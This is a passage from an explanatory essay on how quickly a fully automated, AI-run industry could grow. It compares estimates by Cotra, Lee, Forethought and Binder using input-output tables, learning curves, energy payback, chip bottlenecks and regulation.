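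Faster AI research would not bring production forward by the same amount. If research parity came in 2027 instead of 2030, there would have been three fewer years of robot production by then, and AI would depend on human hands for longer. Cotra expects regulation, culture and physical bottlenecks to delay adoption in the AI industry by no more than a couple of years once AI has the necessary abilities. She argues that the industry is keen on new technology and not heavily regulated, and that AI companies could take over suppliers that moved too slowly. This is plausible for chip design and office work, but less so for the thousands of specialised suppliers, which AI companies would have to buy, understand and re-equip.

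### What would change their minds

Cotra would look first at robot hands. She wants to know whether anyone could build an excellent one for $100 million, because that would show whether engineers don't know how or companies just have no reason to pay for it. She would also plot how hands improve and how many humanoid robots are made over time. If general-purpose robotics stagnated for the next couple of years, she would expect AI to take longer to become self-sufficient through robots. She also thinks very capable AI might skip ordinary robots and develop tiny self-replicating machines, perhaps partly biological.

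Lee would watch how many humanoids companies make, what they can do, and above all what they cost to buy and repair. Many cheap, reliable robots with poor hands would still impress him, because people could redesign machines with bigger knobs. A rapid rise in the number of robots would suggest he was wrong, even if the robots were not amazing.

Humanoid shipments are growing rapidly, so by the numbers alone, that sign has begun to appear. But Denain and Rivière found that most buyers so far have not wanted the robots for useful work. A fairer version of Lee's test would count only robots that do paid work, and would also count the hours people spend repairing them. The abilities Cotra is watching have clearly not stagnated. Erdil expects AI to control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed by next year, which offers another early check.

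If specialised machines spread quickly through mines, power plants and chip factories while humanoids remained rare, Cotra would count this as progress, because machines would be taking over more of AI production. Lee would instead see it as a sign that people were still essential, because each machine would need a person to load, unload or repair it.

Counting these people directly could show which view is right. Cotra wants researchers to map the whole chain of AI production, list what people and machines do at each step, and work out how many people could disappear without affecting the AI. If the number of people needed for a given amount of AI fell from tens of millions to a few hundred thousand and kept falling, specialised machines would be taking over people's work without humanoid robots. If the number stopped falling, the remaining jobs would show which abilities robots lacked.

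## How fast fully automated industry could grow

If machines did every job in mining, construction, power generation and manufacturing, a shortage of workers would no longer limit output, because factories could make robots along with other machines. Forethought uses the term "industrial explosion" for the fast, accelerating growth that could follow. The speed of that growth matters for premise 4, which assumes that physical industry stays slow. Physical output now takes decades to double, and Denain and Rivière put the average doubling time of robot production, with people running the factories, at about three years.

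### Two rough estimates

In 2025 Forethought estimated how fast robots could multiply with present physical technology, if AI could control them as well as people control their own bodies. One estimate compares what factories contain with what they produce. In 2022 US manufacturing added $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. (Forethought printed both figures in billions, which must be a slip, because all private plant and equipment in the US is worth about $27 trillion, according to Binder's series of posts *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026).) If everything the factories produced were more factory, they would match their own value in

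5.4 / 2.6 = 2.1 years

This assumes the new equipment stands idle until the doubling is complete. If it were used as soon as it was built, growth would compound and the doubling would take about 1.4 years.

Forethought then adjusts its two-year estimate of the doubling time. The estimate rises slightly because complex factories take a long time to build. Labour makes up about half of production costs, and robots would not be free, but Forethought expects the gain from running factories day and night to outweigh this. Better management by AI might then cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four, to between six months and a year.

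The other estimate is of how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked around the clock, and twice as well as the average person, would do $240,000 worth of work a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months.

A doubling time of five months is too short, because a robot's price covers only a small part of the cost of the factory that made it. Companies might spread the cost of a factory over ten years. If robots doubled every two years, companies would have to recover that cost in two, so each robot's price would have to include five times as much of it. But a robot also does about five times as much work in two years as in five months, so its work would roughly cover the higher price. Forethought estimates a doubling time of one to two years, then halves this because AI could replace the engineers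 and office staff who may account for half of a robot's cost.

Both estimates therefore come out at about a year or less. Their agreement is weak evidence, because each depends on several guesses that could be wrong by a factor of two. Forethought also gives a longer estimate in its appendix, "a few years", partly because solar panels, smartphones and electric cars doubled about every two years when demand for them was high.

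Both methods also measure money rather than machines. Manufacturing's $2.6 trillion includes food and medicine, which cannot be used to build more machines. The robot's $240,000 is based on wages when workers are scarce, and those wages would fall if robots became plentiful.

### Counting what industries buy from one another

Binder deals with part of this problem by using input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950 and came within a couple of percentage points. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate the fastest rate at which an economy described in this way could grow.

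The calculation needs two tables of numbers. Table A lists the inputs that each industry uses up to make one unit of output, such as the ore that goes into steel. Table K lists the equipment it must hold to make one unit a year, such as the furnace. Let x be the list of every industry's yearly output. After the industries have used up their inputs, (I − A)x is left, where I is the identity matrix, which leaves x unchanged. Growing at a rate g takes gKx of new equipment a year. If everything left over becomes new equipment, then

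(I − A)x = gKx

The solution gives both the growth rate g and the mix of industries that can sustain it. The doubling time is 0.69/g, so industry doubles every year if g is 0.69 per year.

Take an economy with only two industries, one making machines and the other making materials:

| | For 1 unit of machines a year | For 1 unit of materials a year |
|---|---|---|
| Machines used up | 0 | 0.1 |
| Materials used up | 0.4 | 0 |
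| Machines held as equipment | 0.5 | 1 |

In matrix form, A = [[0, 0.1], [0.4, 0]] and K = [[0.5, 1], [0, 0]]. Suppose the economy makes 100 machines a year:

1. The machines take 40 units of materials.
2. Making those materials uses up 4 machines, which leaves 96.
3. The machine industry holds 50 machines as equipment and the materials industry holds 40, for a total of 90.
4. Adding 96 machines a year to a stock of 90 gives g = 96/90, or about 1.07 a year.

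The economy doubles in about eight months. If a tenth of the equipment wore out each year, nine of the 96 new machines would be replacements. The growth rate would fall to 87/90, or about 0.97 per year, and doubling would take nearly nine months.

### What the US tables give

The US tables for 2017 track 402 industries, and *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses the 398 that can be matched with a product. Binder replaces all labour with data centres and $30,000 robots but otherwise keeps 2017 production methods. He then adds complications one at a time. The table gives the doubling time in months for three ways of running the equipment: for its present hours, around the clock with normal maintenance stops, and nonstop, which is a theoretical limit.

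| Included in the calculation | Present hours | Around the clock | Never stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 14 | 10 | 6 |
| Cost of robots and computing | 15 | 11 | 7 |
| Costlier mining and energy | 16 | 12 | 7 |
| Construction and delivery delays | 18 | 14 | 9 |
| Spending on consumption | 36 | 26 | 15 |

Each row includes everything above it. The delays average six months for buildings and one month for equipment. Six months corresponds to about a year of construction, because a company buys materials throughout a project and so has its money tied up for only about half the construction time.

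Consumption has the largest effect on how fast fully automated industry could grow. Americans now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most investment replaces worn-out equipment. Adding many more factories would be pointless without people to work in them. Robots would do that work, but growth would still depend on how much of the output their owners reinvested.

Robots make up little of the economy. In the fastest-growing mix, robot factories account for 1.4% of output and data centres for 0.5%, while machinery rises from 1% to 17% and construction from 5% to 20%. This is why a payback period is a poor guide to growth. A $30,000 robot replacing $30-an-hour labour around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks, but it would need presses, furnaces and buildings that take much longer to reproduce.

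Binder's essay goes too far, though, in saying that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would not affect growth significantly. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the doubling time would lengthen from 11 months to 18 if robots cost ten times as much and AI needed ten times the computing. That is a significant slowdown, although growth would still be very fast by present standards.

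### The first doubling

The yearly doubling applies to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Today's economy has too many shops and offices and too few machine-tool factories. In Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder models the shift from today's mix to the right one. He measures the economy's size by its energy output because every industry needs energy and power plants are slow to build.

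If there are no construction delays and everything above today's consumption is reinvested, energy output takes 2.4 years to double with equipment running around the clock, and 4.3 years at present hours. With half-year construction delays, half of output reinvested and equipment running around the clock, the first doubling takes 4.3 years. The next takes only 2.3 years, because by then industry has shifted towards making equipment. Tearing down existing buildings for parts would save a few months at most, because people still need most of them and houses contain little that a factory can use.

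The model passes 20 million robots after about four years. This roughly matches Epoch AI's estimate for a surge in demand with human labour, though the model assumes AI can replace every worker from the first day.

In the Cotra and Lee debate, Lee forecasts that it would take 10 to 20 years to go from a capable prototype to 100 million or a billion robots. This is closer to the numbers above than it first appears. Growing from 100,000 robots to 100 million takes ten doublings, so reaching 100 million in that time implies a doubling time of one to two years. His late date for self-sufficient AI must therefore depend mainly on when such a prototype arrives and whether machines can take over every remaining job.

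### Learning curves

Factories usually get cheaper at making something as they make more of it. 80,000 Hours' *How quickly could robots scale up?* (2025) assumes that each doubling of production cuts the cost by 20%, as happened with solar power, and gives a range of 5% to 40% for other industries. A thousandfold increase is about ten doublings, so the cost of a $100,000 robot would fall to

$100,000 × 0.8^10 = about $11,000

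The result is very sensitive to the rate. At 5% per doubling the robot would still cost about $60,000, and at 40% only about $600.

If all equipment became cheaper in this way, growth would speed up, because the same output would buy more new equipment. Forethought collects estimates of how many doublings of production it takes to halve costs. The estimates are three for the whole economy, between one and ten for most industries, and 0.2 for computer chips, an extreme case. Forethought concludes that the growth rate of robots would probably double after every one to five doublings in their number.

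Let n be the number of times industry must double in size for its growth rate to double. If industry starts by doubling once a year and speeds up smoothly, it will be doubling every week after about 1.4 × n years. The table also shows how fast industry would be growing once it had grown 3,000-fold, which is about how much solar power on Earth could increase the total energy supply.

| n | Growth before industry doubles weekly | Time to get there | Doubling time after 3,000-fold growth |
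|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52-fold | 1.4 years | 3 hours |
| 3 | 140,000-fold | 4.2 years | 25 days |
| 5 | 380 million-fold | 7.1 years | 10 weeks |

With n at three or five, industry would run out of energy on Earth before it could double every week, unless it also used far less energy per unit of output. Forethought gets a much shorter doubling time, a few hours in its median case, because it counts only humanoid robots. Their number grows from fewer than 100,000 to 100 trillion, a billionfold increase. Factories and power plants start from a much larger base, so they have far less room to grow. Forethought acknowledges that any equipment with a slower learning curve could hold back the rest.

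In the two-industry example, halving the equipment that the machine industry needs would reduce the total stock from 90 machines to 65. Growth would rise by 38% instead of doubling, because the materials industry would still need as much equipment as before.

In Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder calculates from input-output tables that the maximum growth rate with free labour has more than halved since 1947. If experience had made industry better at reproducing itself, that rate should have risen. Over the same period, companies replaced expensive workers with machines, which lowered costs but raised the amount of equipment needed per unit of output. Learning curves measured over those decades include the savings on labour, so they are a poor guide to how fast growth could accelerate in an economy without workers.

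The same finding suggests that industry could easily grow faster by using more labour and less machinery. With cheap robot labour, a 1947 steel mill with fifty workers and little machinery could be a better design than a 2017 mill with five workers and a lot of machinery. Companies could also leave out offices and drivers' cabs, run every plant nearly as well as the best ones, and build cheap equipment that wears out quickly. In an economy that doubles every year, a machine built to last 30 years spends nearly all its life as a tiny part of the total stock, so durability is hardly worth paying for. With such changes, Binder's central estimate of the doubling time falls to between four and eight months without any new technology. He is more confident about the savings from removing offices than about those from making equipment less durable.

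### Could industry double in days or weeks?

Forethought thinks doubling times could eventually shrink to days or weeks. Its evidence is that fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, which shows that complicated physical things with brains can copy themselves that fast. Forethought imagines very small machines doing the same and then building larger ones.

Flies and rats show that physics allows fast copying, but copying is easier for them because they eat food that other organisms have already made, whereas an automated economy would have to start from rock, air and sunlight. They also don't need chip factories to make any of their parts.

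Part 4 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* tries to use engineering to work out how fast automated industry could grow. The energy an energy system produces limits how fast it can grow. If the system takes P years to generate the energy used to build it, its annual growth rate, g, can be at most 1/P. For today's solar power and the industry behind it, P is about 1.6 years, so an economy running entirely on solar panels would need at least about 13 months to double.

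Most of the material in a solar panel is there to make it last for decades. Binder designed a minimal system, with thin panels, batteries and 1,000 kilometres of power lines, to last a single year. It would generate as much energy as it took to build in about ten days. The system could double in 16 days, including the factories that make it and the delays in supplying them, and the doubling times for all his versions fell between about ten days and a month. The design depends on a type of solar cell that companies do not yet make at scale. It also covers only energy, and Binder says that robots, vehicles and chips might take longer because their supply chains are more complex.

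Delays become more important as growth speeds up. If equipment could reproduce itself at a rate a but took τ years to build and install, the growth rate would be the solution of

g = a × e^(−gτ)

The next table compares growth with no delay and growth with a delay of six months.

| Rate a per year | Doubling time with no delay | Doubling time with a six-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 months | 12 months |
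| 2 | 4 months | 7 months |
| 10 | 25 days | 3 months |

Making equipment ten times as productive shortens the doubling time only about fourfold in the last column. Chips would be an especially serious problem. If a wafer takes three months to pass through a chip factory and the economy doubles every week, the wafers finished today were started when the economy was about 1/8,000 of its current size. Either chip production would have to become much faster or take up a far larger share of the economy, or the economy would have to grow more slowly. Doubling in weeks may be possible for solar panels and steel, but nobody has shown how an economy that runs on advanced chips could double that fast.

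### Jobs that machines still cannot do

All these calculations assume that machines can do everything. Binder considers what would happen if people still had to do one task in 20. If human labour is treated as the import, the import rule implies that production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of people. He expects that someone will probably have found a way to automate the last tasks by then.

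The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that every worker freed from the other 19 tasks could do the remaining one. If only a tenth of them had the skill or lived in the right place, output could only double before workers for that task ran short. The remaining task might also take long practice to learn, such as finding an unfamiliar fault in an EUV machine. A 20-fold expansion takes a little over four doublings, so at one doubling a year AI would have only about four years to master the jobs that had proved hardest to automate. That might be plenty of time for AI that could already do everything else, but Binder offers no evidence about those jobs.

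### Prices and scarce machines

Input-output tables are in dollars, so the method works only if dollar values track physical quantities. Leontief's steel forecast suggests that they often do over five years. They don't in Ireland, where multinational companies report profits they earned elsewhere, making Irish output look enormous compared with the equipment in the country. *The AI Industrial Explosion* covers 18 rich countries but leaves Ireland out of the median for this reason, and Britain because its equipment figures look unreliable. Results for the other countries are comparable to those for the US.

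Averages can also miss a shortage of one type of machine within a large industry. One reader of the series suggested that advanced chip production would be the main obstacle to doubling industry every year. Binder replied that chipmaking uses too small a share of all equipment to slow the economy much once the mix of industries has adjusted, and that companies could make up for long delivery times by starting more production earlier. But he said he had not studied chips in detail and could be missing a bottleneck within a larger sector.

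The reader's worry is well founded for the early years. ASML plans to increase its output of standard EUV machines by about 30% a year, which would double it every 2.6 years. More spending cannot immediately create another supplier of mirrors, even though mirrors are a small share of the economy. Another commenter pointed out that older kinds of chip would be much easier to make in large numbers. If robots could run on those, most of industry could expand while advanced chips stayed scarce. That would help physical growth more than the chip production loop, which needs the best chips available.

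### Raw materials and energy

Mining makes up only about 1% of output, so Binder argues that even large increases in its cost would slow growth only slightly. Copper is the metal he worries about most. Mines now dig ore that is about 0.5% copper. In an economy ten times as large, they would have to dig ore that is about 0.15% copper, and each tonne of copper would take roughly 3.3 times as much mining equipment. Below about 0.1%, copper atoms are scattered through ordinary rock, and extracting them could take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Aluminium can replace copper in most wiring, though the wires have to be thicker.

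Oil is a real limit. Building enough equipment for an economy four times the present size would use up most of the world's reserves, and burning coal instead would be catastrophic for the climate. *The AI Industrial Explosion* compares the alternatives, with equipment running around the clock and no construction delays:

| Energy source | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Fossil fuels at present costs | 11 months |
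| Fossil fuels, with oil and gas needing 5 times the equipment | 14 months |
| Nuclear power | 17 months |
| Solar power with four hours of batteries | 18 months |

Binder agreed with a commenter that four hours of batteries would not be enough, so solar would grow somewhat more slowly than the table implies. Clean energy would lengthen the doubling time by at least half, but leave it far shorter than the decades industry now takes to double.

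### Laws and institutions

Governments could slow an industrial explosion even if no physical limit did. Binder accepts that regulation would delay one, but thinks preventing it would be very hard, because an automated economy could start almost anywhere and a country that refused to build one would soon fall behind those that did. If such an economy doubled every year, a country with a two-year head start would produce four times as much as a rival growing at the same rate. Notes to a Forethought interview with him describe restraint as "unstable" for this reason.

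In a simple model from Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, investors put a fixed share of national output each year into a fully automated sector that reinvests everything it makes. The sector matches the rest of the economy in about five years if that share is 13%, and in about twelve years if it is only 0.1%. So a country that allowed robots into a few industrial zones could still end up with a mainly automated economy, provided those zones could make everything they needed.

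In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to transform society, but at a pace set more by human and organisational change than by AI's abilities. AI may find new drugs quickly, for example, but clinical trials still take years, so they ask whether testing could safely be made faster. They also note that people resist self-driving cars even where the cars are safer than human drivers. Narayanan and Kapoor set out the wider view in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), where they count even electricity and the internet as "normal".

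Their essay does not discuss factories, but a factory also needs land, permits and inspections. Binder's faster estimates assume that AI removes all regulatory delay, which is generous. But delay alone would not change his answer much. In his model, an average two-year delay for buildings lengthens the doubling time from 11 months to 17. Companies that expected to grow could also apply for permits years ahead.

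A limit on the number of approvals would matter more. Suppose that human officials have to approve every new factory and can approve 20% more each year than the year before. The number of factories would then take nearly four years to double in the long run, however quickly robots could build them. AI could read the applications, since that is knowledge work, but a society might want people to keep the decision. Binder's argument that someone will eventually automate the last one in 20 tasks does not account for tasks that people choose to keep, because better robots will not remove them.

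Competition between countries would put pressure on such a rule. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill consider why authoritarian governments might have an advantage in industrial growth. But countries also depend on one another's machines. Export restrictions already keep ASML's EUV machines out of China, even though Chinese companies would buy them. A country that wanted an industrial explosion would have the same problem with every machine it could not yet make, and its suppliers' governments could decide how fast it started.

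The calculation in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* gives the speed of growth that present production methods would allow if machines did all the work and their owners reinvested most of the output. It relies on input-output tables, which cannot show whether owners and governments would choose that. A reader who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), commented that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but shows "very little about its likelihood", which is a fair criticism of the essay's title.
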